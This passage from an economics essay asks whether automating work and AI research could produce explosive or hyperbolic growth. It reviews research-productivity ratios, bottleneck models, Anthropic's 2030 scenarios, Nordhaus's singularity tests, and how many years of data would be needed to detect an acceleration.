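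But innovation can raise that ceiling. Doubling the output people get from each unit of energy would also double the maximum, to about 520 times today's output. Murphy's conclusion therefore depends on such improvement ending. Physics sets a minimum amount of energy for lifting a weight or heating a room, but no known law fixes how much people will value the result. His argument against endless growth in physical production is strong, but it is weaker when applied to value.

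World output has risen about 100-fold since 1820, and even the strict version's 260-fold ceiling would allow another rise of that size. At 30% growth a year, that would take about 18 years. Limits on energy and heat therefore wouldn't prevent an explosion from starting, though they could end it within a few decades.

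## How do models of AI-driven growth use this history?

Explosive growth could begin despite limits on energy and heat, but something would have to start it. Models in which AI starts it use the long record of growth in two ways, which depend on different parts of the evidence.

One way to use this history is to treat it as a base rate. World output now grows more than fifty times as fast as it did in the ancient world, so growth rates can change enormously, and we shouldn't assume they never will again. This argument doesn't require a theory of why growth sped up, but without one we can infer very little about when the next change will come. Estimates of the chance of another jump, based on the two past ones, range from about 2% to 40% per century.

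The other approach is to treat the record as evidence for a mechanism. If more people once led to more ideas, more output and then more people, AI could restart that loop by replacing people in it. This argument hardly depends on how many people were alive in 1 CE, but it does require that the loop once worked and that it stopped because richer families had fewer children, rather than because ideas ran out.

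Davidson's 2021 report was the first full statement of the argument from mechanism. In it, he asked whether world output might grow by 30% a year or more before 2100. He described a new loop in which more ideas lead to more AI systems, which produce more ideas. According to *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023), he thought there was a more than 30% chance that people would develop human-level AI in time for such growth by 2100. That estimate is a judgement about AI and could not be derived from data on past output.

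In their 2023 review, *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave three reasons why AI might raise the growth rate about tenfold. First, an economy whose workforce grows along with its output has increasing returns. Second, companies could expand an AI workforce far faster than people can raise children. Third, automating many jobs within a few years would cause a burst of output. They also considered nine objections, including regulation and physical bottlenecks. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive, but concluded that high confidence in explosive growth wasn't justified. The long-run growth record supports only the first reason, since the other two would be just as plausible if growth had never accelerated before.

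### Machines in place of people

In Kremer's theory, better technology supports more people. The same algebra works for machines. Suppose AI and robots do all the work, so that output Y depends on technology A, the stock of machines K and a fixed supply of land and natural resources:

Y = A·K^α

Owners add machines until output per machine falls to c, the level that just covers a machine's cost. The stock of machines is then

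K = (A/c)^(1/(1−α))

If 10% of income goes to the owners of land and resources, α is 0.9 and the exponent is 10. A 1% improvement in technology therefore supports 10% more machines. In Kremer's farming economy, with α at two-thirds, the same improvement supported only 3% more people.

If this multiplier is m and research effort grows in line with the number of machines, research effort rises as A^m. In Charles Jones's equation for new ideas, the growth rate of technology is then proportional to A^(mλ−β), where λ measures the gain from adding researchers and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth accelerates if m × λ/β is greater than 1.

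The ratio λ/β is the percentage by which technology improves, in the long run, for each 1% increase in research effort. The figures from Bloom and colleagues gave a β of about 3.5 for the US economy with λ set to 1, so the ratio is about 0.29.

| Who does the research | Extra research effort from 1% better technology | λ/β needed for growth to accelerate | λ/β in modern data |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in a farming economy | 3% | 0.33 | 0.29 (US economy) |
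| Machines that do all work | 10% | 0.10 | 0.29 (US economy) |
| AI software on a fixed stock of chips | 1% | 1.00 | 1.39 (AI software) |

A fully automated economy easily passes the test, even though ideas have become much harder to find. Growth would keep accelerating until the share of income going to land and resources reached about 29%. Their share might well rise that far, because their supply is fixed and they become more valuable as everything else multiplies, and the growth explosion would then stall after it had begun.

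The long-run data supply the ratio of 0.29 used in this argument, and Kremer's comparison of isolated regions is some evidence that such a loop once operated. But the result depends on machines doing all the work, including building more machines. In the United States today, capital earns about 40% of income and workers earn the rest. With α at 0.4, m is only 1.7, and multiplying it by 0.29 gives about 0.5, so growth would fade. Trammell and Korinek likewise find, across several kinds of model, that automating production alone would have dramatic effects if machines could replicate themselves.

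### When AI does AI research

The third row of the table doesn't require robots. Programming AI systems and running experiments on them are mostly digital work, so AI might take over this work long before it can build houses. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) examine what would happen if AI took over this research.

Chan and colleagues measure the research workforce by how much work the available chips can do. OpenAI alone can generate about 10^13 tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of tests, AI models used around 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with an allowance for an error of a factor of ten either way. They assume that AI as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than today's systems.

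If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Effective research labour L is therefore C·A, where C is computing power and A is now the efficiency of the software. Putting this into the equation for new ideas gives

dA/dt = δ·(C·A)^λ·A^(1−β) = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

With C held fixed, this is the hyperbolic growth law with a scale effect B = λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ > β, that is, if λ/β > 1.

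Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which are averages of estimates for three areas of AI research. The ratio of λ to β is 1.39, and B is 0.39. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next three take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start, and the curve reaches infinity two months later.

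By the time progress is ten times as fast, the software must be about 370 times as efficient. Nobody knows whether that much improvement is possible on the same chips. Chan and colleagues expect the ratio to fall below 1 eventually, because computation has physical limits.

A λ of 1.40 is also unusual, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ord assumes that λ can't exceed 1, since researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Capping λ at 1 and leaving β at 1.01 would put the ratio of λ to β just below 1, and there would be no explosion, because progress accelerates only if the ratio is above 1. But λ and β are hard to estimate separately, and the data constrain their ratio better. If the ratio is 1.39 and λ is 1, then β is 0.72 and B is 0.28. Progress still becomes ten times as fast, but after 23 months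 instead of 17, because the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, which is now smaller.

### How sure can we be of the ratio?

For the three areas of AI research, the central estimates of λ/β lie between about 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are very wide, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Two of the three intervals include values below 1, where progress would slow after full automation.

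The estimates may also be too high, because they come from a period when companies were rapidly adding computing power. Some software improvements, such as the design behind today's language models, help far more when computing power is plentiful. Crediting those gains to researchers would overstate what more researchers could achieve on a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, so they could instead be too low. The measure of research effort is also crude, because it counts the people who published papers in each area.

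In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) challenges the assumption that AI researchers are interchangeable. If they were, a large enough group of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than the person who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. His model therefore separates gains in efficiency, which let the same chips do more of the work AI can already do, from gains in capability, which let AI do work that only people could do before.

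An explosion requires improvements in both AI capability and efficiency. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans slow everything down. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks. Capability and efficiency each have their own version of the ratio, and the outcome depends on the lower one. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. It never occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, but occurs in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

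Recent evidence suggests that a self-sustaining acceleration in software is about as likely as not once AI can take over enough of the research. Tadepalli's model leaves out some obstacles, including a possible shortage of computing power for experiments and training. Chan and colleagues report that such a shortage would prevent the acceleration if useful experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest models, but they don't know whether they do.

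The long record contributes little to these numbers. The equation comes from economists' work on long-run growth, but its parameters come from recent AI research. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers have checked such models only against growth of a few percent a year.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, show that an explosion would be hard to recognize even if the equation were right. In their version, improvements arrive at random moments, and each makes the next one likely to come sooner. They use the values 1.40 and 1.01 for illustration and derive a formula for how many improvements an observer must see to tell acceleration from a steady pace. If each improvement is worth 10%, the formula gives about 29 improvements for a 5% error rate. By then, about two-thirds of the expected time to the singularity has passed. This assumes an ideal observer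 who sees every improvement as it happens and already knows the starting pace.

### From software to the whole economy

A ratio of 1.39 for software doesn't mean that growth in the whole economy would explode, because the ratio varies greatly between fields. It is about 0.29 for the US economy and about 5 for computer chips, because the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year (with continuous compounding) while research effort grew by only 6.8%. Software is also unusual because improving it directly increases the number of AI researchers, whereas a better crop or a cheaper building material does not.

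Faster progress in software could still spread to other fields. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which research in each sector makes research in other sectors more productive. They add a second feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

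A simplified case shows how the sectors combine. Suppose the AI research workforce depends on the quality of both software and chips. If AI does all software research and a share f of chip research, and its contribution to chip research is proportional to that share, growth accelerates when

(λ/β for software) + f·(λ/β for chips) > 1

With a ratio of 0.9, software research alone would slow down. But if AI also does 5% of chip research, and the ratio there is 5, that adds 0.25 and brings the total to 1.15. The 5 is probably too high, because the research effort behind it includes laboratories and equipment as well as people. The example also ignores the years it takes to build chip factories. Still, it shows why an estimate for software alone could miss an explosion.

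In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research and 5% of research elsewhere, and a singularity follows within six years. Past research data provide evidence on how hard ideas are to find, and the loop from output to research resembles Kremer's, with spending on machines in place of population growth. But the six-year figure comes from recent trends in AI progress and assumptions about how much research AI will do.

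### Slow tasks

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti expect a much slower change. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), they use the history of American automation to estimate how production depends on its separate tasks. They call the tasks that machines do badly "weak links", which hold output back however cheap everything else becomes. In their model, AI speeds up growth, but only gradually, over decades.

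The lower the elasticity of substitution between tasks, the more the slow ones hold output back. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use an elasticity of 0.5 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* and report that Jones and Tonetti assume an even lower value. In an extreme case, machines do their share of the work at no cost and in unlimited quantities, and the displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks. Output can then rise at most to (1−a)^(−1/(1−σ)) times its original level, where a is the share of work that machines do and σ is the elasticity.

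| Share of work automated | Maximum output, elasticity 0.5 | Maximum output, elasticity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| One third | 2.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 4 times | 2.4 times |
| 90% | 100 times | 18 times |
| 99% | 10,000 times | 316 times |

Automating half of all work within twenty years could add at most about 7% a year to growth if the elasticity is 0.5, and about 4% if it is 0.2. Growth would drop back once automation stopped. Most of the potential gain comes from automating the last few tasks, which are probably the hardest.

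Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. According to the formula for maximum output, sustaining growth of 30% a year would require the share of work that people do to halve about every five years if the elasticity is 0.5, and about every three years if it is 0.2. Past automation has been far slower, which supports the caution of Jones and Tonetti. But earlier machines couldn't do most office work, so their record may be a poor guide to how quickly AI will spread.

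### The time each round takes

In the equations so far, every improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new AI system before that system can help build the next one. Ord calls this period the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations and epidemics.

If every round of improvement takes at least some fixed time, there can be no finite-time singularity. Only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, however large, so capability is still finite on that date.

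A singularity requires the rounds to shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Rounds of 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on add up to 2 years. Rounds of 1 year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. In a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers run on computers whose speed they keep doubling. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, so the singularity comes after four years. Chip designers and factories would have to finish later rounds in hours, and then in seconds.

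Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall close to zero. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. Companies can improve an existing model faster than that and change the software around it in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from such quick fixes to run out unless the model itself gets better.

By the same reasoning, Kremer's loop could never have reached infinity, even if people had gone on having large families, because children take many years to grow up and invent anything.

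Software quality could grow explosively even if it never became infinite. Li and colleagues find that with a fixed delay, the logarithm of software quality is eventually multiplied by λ/β in each round. If that ratio is 1.39 and there are four rounds a year, the logarithm grows by a factor of about 3.7 a year. Software quality that had already risen to 100 times its starting level would then reach 24 million times the starting level a year later, if nothing else limited it.

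Ord considers a gentler path more plausible, in which each round improves AI by the same percentage. On this path, progress speeds up while people hand research over to machines and the rounds get shorter. It settles into a faster exponential once the rounds can't get any shorter, and eventually levels off. In growth data, this would look more like one of Hanson's jumps than a hyperbola. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also finds that the length of the development cycle limits the acceleration when research is very fast, and that if organizations share their improvements, the whole field can accelerate even when no single organization could alone.

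All of these results are mathematical and don't depend on historical data.

### Anthropic's scenarios

*What will our economic future look like?*, published by the AI company Anthropic, models the US economy up to 2030 under three scenarios. The table combines its figures with the shares of work from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

| Scenario | Share of tasks AI does by 2030 | US output in 2030 compared with no AI | Effect on growth |
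|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% higher | Adds less than half a percentage point |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% higher | About twice the normal rate |
| Extreme | Nearly a third | 32.4% higher | Reaches 15% a year |

Korinek and colleagues, who built the model, attach no probabilities to the scenarios. The user chooses how many tasks AI can do, how widely people adopt it, how much it raises productivity, and whether it replaces workers or helps them. The model then calculates the effects on output, wages and jobs. When Anthropic asked 10,980 Americans about these choices, the typical answers produced a result close to the substantial scenario. This result reflects what people expect and isn't evidence about what AI will do.

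Little of the growth in the extreme scenario comes from the historical loop. Faster discovery of new ideas raises output per worker by well under 1% in all three scenarios, because research still depends on physical work. Nearly all the gain comes from AI taking over existing tasks within a few years. This is the burst of output that Erdil and Besiroglu described. It would fade once AI had taken over the tasks it could do, so growth of 15% in 2030 would be weak evidence about growth in 2040.

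The long-run data help set the assumed rate of economic growth without AI, and Bloom and colleagues' findings determine the assumed difficulty of finding new ideas. The three scenarios differ only in their assumptions about AI.

Korinek and colleagues say their model can't produce a singularity, because it leaves out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up. They think it probably understates AI's effect on innovation, and several economists who reviewed it agreed. Other reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. The model also assumes no rapid advances in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030.

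In the extreme scenario, capital owners' share of income rises from 40% to 55%. Nordhaus proposed a rising capital share as one sign of an approaching singularity.

### The case for 4–5% growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) expect rapid advances in AI but much less economic growth than many people at AI companies do. They think growth above 10% a year in advanced economies is extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years, and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. That baseline would still be more than twice the recent US rate of about 2%, but they stress that it isn't a forecast and that the uncertainty is enormous.

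Moll and Imas accept that standard growth theory allows an explosion. If machines replace workers, firms can keep adding machines without running short of people to use them, as in the fully automated version of Kremer's economy. But they doubt that the real economy will meet all five conditions they say an explosion requires. Automation has to be fast and cover the whole economy. People have to keep spending heavily on the things AI makes cheap. Someone has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest to produce it. AI-driven cyberattacks mustn't destroy too much of the gain. And AI has to automate research in a way that makes technology improve explosively.

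Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, points out that computing has become vastly cheaper over the decades while its share of the economy has stayed roughly constant. Each time the price has halved, people have bought about twice as much, so their spending has stayed about the same. If they bought 2.3 times as much, spending would rise by 15% with each halving, and computing would gradually take over the economy. If they bought only 1.7 times as much, its share would shrink. Quiggin thinks AI that could do almost anything might break this pattern, but he currently finds it a little more plausible that AI will transform a few fields, such as programming and mathematics, and leave many others largely unchanged.

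The condition about research is less well supported. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% even though faster innovation adds almost nothing. Anthropic says this would probably require AI that improves itself, but self-improving AI isn't the same as an explosion in technology across the economy. Rapid automation of office work could be enough for a few years of double-digit growth, but it couldn't keep growth that high for decades.

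Moll and Imas also suggest thinking about how rich people will become instead of how fast the economy will grow. Growth of 4.7% a year for 15 years would make people twice as rich, and 16.6% would make them ten times as rich. They expect most people who start from the level of income to end up with a lower growth forecast. This approach is a useful check on casual predictions of 30% growth, which would make people 51 times as rich over the same period. It is weak evidence about AI, because our sense of what is plausible comes from living with 2% growth.

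They therefore use the long-run data mainly as a baseline, the modern growth rate of 2%. They get from there to 4–5% by judging how quickly businesses will adopt AI and what people will buy. They have also bet that growth in US output per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. The bet tests only part of their claim, because a year of 12% growth would contradict it but would not make them lose the bet.

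## Do the latest economic figures show an acceleration, and could they?

On 17 October 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told economists, bankers and policymakers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that "the singularity is here". He published the text of the lecture two days later in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He uses "singularity" to mean that AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up, and he thinks 2026 brought convincing evidence that this has begun. If he is right, the economy should eventually grow faster too, though official statistics might take years to show it.

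### What the claim rests on

Almost all of Clark's evidence concerns what AI systems can do. He mentions that AI has helped solve famous mathematical problems, such as the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, and that AI systems operate laboratory equipment. He also cites test scores. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, rose from 2% in November 2024 to 94%. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects, rose from 8% in January 2025 to 67.7%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 49 of 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, and in several cases the experts' own answers turned out to be wrong.

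In *Import AI 482*, Clark describes a newer test of scientific judgment. AI agents had to measure how a material conducts heat, using a simulator that sometimes had the physics wrong. At their default settings, only GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 coped reliably when the simulator left out real physics.

These results show that AI has improved very quickly, but they are weak evidence of how fast the economy is growing. Test scores are also a poor measure of acceleration, because a score can jump from 2% to 94% when models reach the difficulty level the test's designers chose, and after that it has almost no room to rise.

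The closest Clark comes to a production figure is that Anthropic's researchers write almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. Li and colleagues cite a similar figure from OpenAI, where coding agents ran for 3.1 working days for every day a person worked by mid-August 2026. They caution that such figures don't measure effective research labour. Code and running time are inputs to research, so ten times as much code could come with a much smaller increase in useful results.

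The lecture's only figure for the size of an economy is a US gross domestic product (GDP) of $44 trillion by 2030. Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns* traces the number to Anthropic's extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues, who built the model, write that their scenarios "are not predictions", although Reuters' *Anthropic’s Clark says AI’s impact accelerating quickly* (2026) describes an internal Anthropic model as "forecasting" the outcome. The figure assumes that AI spreads through the economy extremely fast, so it isn't evidence that this is happening.

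Clark used to expect much less. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*, he predicted growth of 3–5% a year and rejected talk of 20–30%, partly because the physical world changes more slowly than software. By comparison, the extreme scenario implies average growth of about 9% a year between 2026 and 2030, assuming the economy would otherwise grow about 2% a year.

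Part of the confusion comes from using "singularity" for different events. At a Harvard discussion in September 2026, Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, distinguished a "software singularity", in which AI models keep improving themselves, from an "economic singularity", in which automation might push output towards infinity in a finite time (Zhao Ying, 2026, *Anthropic's Chief Economist Looks Ahead to AI's Future*). Clark's evidence is mainly about the software singularity, and he thinks even that loop of self-improvement is incomplete. In another issue of his newsletter, he writes that AI fully able to improve itself is now more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028.

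### Nordhaus's model

The economist William Nordhaus worked out what an approaching economic singularity should look like in national statistics. He started from the fact that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, yet economic growth didn't accelerate. His explanation is that production also needs labour, energy and materials, so how much cheap information can add to growth depends on how easily it replaces them.

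His model has two inputs. One is information capital K, such as computers and software, whose quality A improves quickly. The other, L, stands for labour and everything else. Output then grows as follows:

growth of output = a × (growth of A + growth of K) + (1 − a) × growth of L

The weight a is the percentage by which output rises when quality-adjusted information capital rises by 1%. In a competitive economy, it equals the share of income that goes to the owners of this capital. If quality-adjusted information capital grows by 20% a year and the other inputs grow by 1%, output grows by about 2% a year when a is 0.05 and about 16% when a is 0.8. Rapid progress in computing therefore matters little to total growth until a becomes large.

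Whether a rises depends on the elasticity of substitution σ, which measures how easily information capital replaces the other inputs. In the standard form of such a model,

a/(1 − a) is proportional to (A·K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

With σ at 1.25, the exponent is 0.2, so each doubling of quality-adjusted capital per worker raises capital's income by about 15% relative to labour's. Raising capital's share of income from 40% to 80% takes about 13 such doublings. With σ at 0.8, each doubling lowers capital's income by 16% relative to labour's, and growth eventually slows to the pace of the slower-growing input. If σ is 1, the shares don't change.

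As a approaches 1, output becomes proportional to A·K. People invest a constant share of that output in more information capital, so doubling the capital's quality doubles the growth rate of its stock. The result is a "Type I" explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but output remains finite at every date. In Nordhaus's simulation, with quality improving by 10% a year, a fixed labour force and σ at 1.25, growth rises past the top of the chart after about 70 years.

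### The six tests

Nordhaus derived six tests from this model and a check on measurement errors, and applied them to US data ending between 2012 and 2015. He counts growth above 20% a year as a singularity.

| Test | Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour | Above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Rising | 1.0% a year in 2000–14, well below its peak in the 1950s | Negative |
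| Capital's share of income | Rising | Up about 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive, but about a century away |
| Capital per unit of output | Rising ever faster | Slowly falling since 1960, then nearly flat | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | Rising slowly | Positive, but more than a century away |
| Productivity growth outside information technology | Rising, if official figures miss gains in computing | No broad rise up to 2014 | Negative |

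The first test matters most in the model, but past data are a poor guide to it. They show how easily earlier machines replaced workers, and AI could change which tasks machines can do. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% a year even though the elasticity between tasks is only 0.5, because AI takes over so many tasks so quickly. So a low measured elasticity doesn't rule out several years of very fast growth.

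The second test uses total factor productivity. By Nordhaus's figures, its growth sped up from the late nineteenth century to the 1950s and has been slow since 1970. The test is good at detecting an acceleration but can't identify the cause, because productivity growth would also rise if firms made better use of older technology.

For the third test, Nordhaus counted all income that didn't go to workers as capital income. This includes depreciation and, for the whole economy, the value of living in one's own home, so he thinks his estimate of the rise in capital's share is probably an upper bound. His model reaches growth of 20% when capital receives 80% of income. At the recent rate of increase, capital's share would reach that level in about 2100, give or take twenty years.

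That projection implies a capital share of roughly 40% in 2015 and 45% in 2026. But Korinek and colleagues, writing in September 2026, still put workers' share at 60%, which leaves 40% for capital. The comparison is rough, because their figure is a rounded starting value for a model and the definitions may differ, but it shows no sign that capital's share has begun to climb faster.

The fourth test compares the stock of capital, adjusted for quality, with output. Information capital grew only modestly faster than output, and it was too small to raise the overall ratio of capital to output. The fifth test is whether information capital makes up a growing share of the total stock. Its share did grow, mainly because companies own more software and other intellectual property, although the share of computers and other information-processing equipment fell in the latest years Nordhaus studied.

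The sixth test addresses the complaint, common in Silicon Valley, that official figures miss most of what computing has achieved. If a software tool doubles in quality and statisticians don't notice, the firms that use it will appear to produce more from the same inputs, so productivity should rise in industries outside information technology. Nordhaus found no broad rise. The test works for tools that businesses use, but not for free apps that people use at home.

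He also looked at consumer spending in 89 categories since 1929. Over time, people spent a slightly smaller share of their money on things that were rapidly getting cheaper, which slowed growth in total consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Spending a growing share on those things could have sped up growth, but it wouldn't have produced a singularity in his model, because growth could never exceed the pace of the fastest-improving industry.

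### Could the tests have warned of a sudden change?

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, and Hanson also remarked that most of the tests had failed. But the result offers little reassurance to someone who, like Hanson, expects an abrupt jump in growth. The dates a century away come from extending past trends, which are little help in predicting a process that starts small and doubles quickly.

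Suppose a new, fully automated sector makes up 0.1% of output and doubles every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 2% a year. After five years, the sector makes up 2.8% of output. Its share has risen by about half a percentage point a year, much like the trend in capital's share that Nordhaus found. If the share kept rising at that rate, it would reach 80% in about 140 more years, but if the sector kept doubling every year, it would take just over seven more years.

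Most fast-growing sectors slow down long before that, but the example shows why the hundred-year dates deserve little weight. The 80% threshold is also specific to Nordhaus's model. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, capital's share of income is only 55% when growth reaches 15%.

The tests are more useful for checking whether growth has already changed. Four of them would have come out differently if computing had been transforming the US economy by 2015, and the productivity results are hard to dismiss.

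### Growth and productivity in 2026

World growth shows no acceleration. The International Monetary Fund forecasts growth of 3.1% for 2026. That is below the 2000–19 average of 3.7% a year and far below the figure of about 8.6% that Roodman's curve requires in 2026 for a singularity in 2047.

US figures look ordinary too. According to Zhao, total factor productivity had not risen markedly at the time of the Harvard discussion, and unemployment was about 4.1%, low by historical standards. The Congressional Budget Office expected long-run growth of 1.7% a year, and the most optimistic forecast at the Federal Reserve was about 2.4%. Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, staff at AI companies, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in each group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but growth of only 2.5% a year.

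The labour market might react before total output does, because companies can stop hiring before they reorganise. Korinek and colleagues describe the effects so far as relatively muted, with mixed evidence on starting wages in the occupations most exposed to AI. They say this may be because AI has only modest economic effects, or because the economy is at the very start of a much larger change.

Data from 2026 can hardly distinguish the three scenarios, because almost all of the difference between them in the model comes after 2027. In the modest scenario, Anthropic says, AI's effect remains hard to see in national figures. If an economy heading for 15% growth looks much like an ordinary one in 2026, ordinary figures are only weak evidence that such growth isn't coming. They do count against the stronger claim that an economic singularity has already arrived.

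### Building data centres and using AI

AI can raise measured growth through companies' spending on data centres, and it may also help businesses that use it produce more with the same resources. The spending can raise measured growth even if AI never makes businesses more productive.

Spending on building data centres counts towards GDP, but it adds to growth only when it rises from one year to the next. Suppose US companies spend $300 billion more on data centres this year than last year. In an economy of about $31 trillion, that adds almost one percentage point to growth. If 60% of the extra money goes on imported chips and equipment, which GDP excludes, the contribution drops to about 0.4 points. If spending stays at the new level next year, it adds nothing to that year's growth.

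Output per hour of work can also rise because workers have more equipment. When capital receives 40% of income, 1% more capital raises output by about 0.4%, even if technology doesn't improve. Total factor productivity removes this effect, so it is a better measure of gains from using AI, although it also rises when a booming economy uses its existing factories more fully.

If companies filled enough buildings with computers, the results of Nordhaus's fourth and fifth tests would both move towards a singularity, even if nobody found a profitable use for the computers. Faster productivity growth in ordinary industries, such as retail or health care, would be much stronger evidence.

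### Why gains may arrive late or go uncounted

McCrory says the range of tasks that models can complete on their own doubles about every four to seven months, but large companies can't use much of that ability right away. They keep data in separate systems, and a model is of little help without access to the relevant records. Companies have to reorganise first, which costs money before it brings any benefit. Measured productivity therefore dips before it rises, a pattern economists call a J-curve.

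For example, a firm might move 5% of its staff from serving customers to preparing its data for AI. Its measured output per worker falls by about 5%. The staff are creating something valuable, but the accounts record their wages as an ordinary cost. Productivity appears to rise quickly once the new system works and the staff return to their old jobs.

McCrory calculates from records of how people use Anthropic's models that current AI could raise annual US labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points if its use spread through the economy over a decade. That would roughly double the 1.7% growth rate in the official long-run forecast. But saving an hour on a task doesn't necessarily produce an hour's worth of extra output. The economist Jason Furman also said at the same event that the parts of the economy AI can't automate might limit the total gain.

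Scientific discoveries take even longer to reach the national accounts. Clark expects a billion virtual scientists to work alongside the world's roughly ten million human ones, but he warns that there are too few laboratories for them. Thousands of proposed drugs add nothing to health or output until someone tests them. A singularity in science could therefore begin years before it shows up in GDP.

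GDP leaves out most of what people do for themselves at home, so if AI helps someone fill in a tax form, the hour saved isn't counted. GDP growth figures can also miss gains from falling prices. Suppose AI services make up 1% of the economy, their true price halves in a year, and people use twice as much. Spending is unchanged, but real output has risen by about 1%. If the official price index misses the fall in price, the statistics show none of that growth.

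Errors of this size could hide a moderate acceleration, but not easily an explosive one. If true growth were 15% and official growth 3%, statisticians would have to miss new goods and services worth about 12% of GDP every year. Within a few years most of the economy would be missing from the accounts, and people would notice the difference in what they could buy.

### How many years of data would settle it?

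Even perfect figures need time, because growth varies from year to year for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Suppose US growth has averaged 2% and typically varies by about 2 percentage points (its standard deviation). We want a test that gives a false alarm only 5% of the time and detects a real rise 80% of the time. If the old average is known exactly and one year's growth doesn't affect the next, the number of years needed is

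years = [(1.645 + 0.842) × 2 / rise in growth]²

The two numbers in the inner brackets are the normal distribution's values for the 5% and the 80%. For a rise of 1 point, the formula gives 4.97², or about 25 years. Because of the square, a rise half as large takes four times as long to detect.

| Lasting rise in growth | Example | Years of data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | Upper limit of Anthropic's modest scenario | 99 |
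| 1 point | Growth goes from 2% to 3% | 25 |
| 1.8 points | McCrory's estimate for current AI | 8 |
| 2 points | Growth doubles, as in Anthropic's substantial scenario | 7 |
| 10 points | Growth goes from 2% to 12% | 1 |

These figures are optimistic. If we have to estimate the old average from the previous 50 years, a rise of 1 point takes 49 years to detect instead of 25. If growth in one year has a correlation of 0.3 with growth in the next, as it might when booms and recessions last for more than a year, it takes 46 years. Data on separate industries or companies could shorten the wait, because a change would stand out sooner where AI is used heavily.

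A 10-point rise in growth would be obvious within a year, since it is five times the usual variation. But the economy might only be recovering from a deep recession or going through a one-time burst of automation, so it would take several more years to show that the higher growth was lasting.

Hyperbolic growth is hard to detect early because it accelerates slowly at first. With B at 0.55 and initial growth of 3% a year, the curve reaches infinity after about 61 years. If yearly growth again varies by 2 percentage points, even a test that uses the exact shape of the curve needs about 25 years of data to detect the acceleration. By then growth has reached 5% a year, and about 36 years remain. So the failure of growth to rise over the past few years can't rule out a hyperbola that started recently, though the decades of slower growth since 1960 do count against an unbroken older one.

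### Would software give an earlier warning?

Researchers could look for acceleration in AI instead of waiting for it to appear in GDP. In Li and colleagues' model, software improvements arrive at random, and an observer uses their timing to decide whether the pace is increasing or steady.

Suppose every improvement doubles the quality of the software and, as in the example from Chan and colleagues, the first doubling takes 4.5 months on average and the singularity is expected after 19 months. To keep the chance of either kind of mistake at 5% or less, the observer needs to see nine doublings, which make the software 512 times as good as at the start. These take about 17.3 months, leaving 1.7 months, or 8.8% of the expected total, before the expected date of the singularity.

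If each improvement is 10%, the observer gets more warning, with about a third of the expected time left, because there are more intervals to compare. A calculation that Li and colleagues haven't fully proved suggests that an observer who doesn't already know the starting pace needs about 1.6 times as many improvements.

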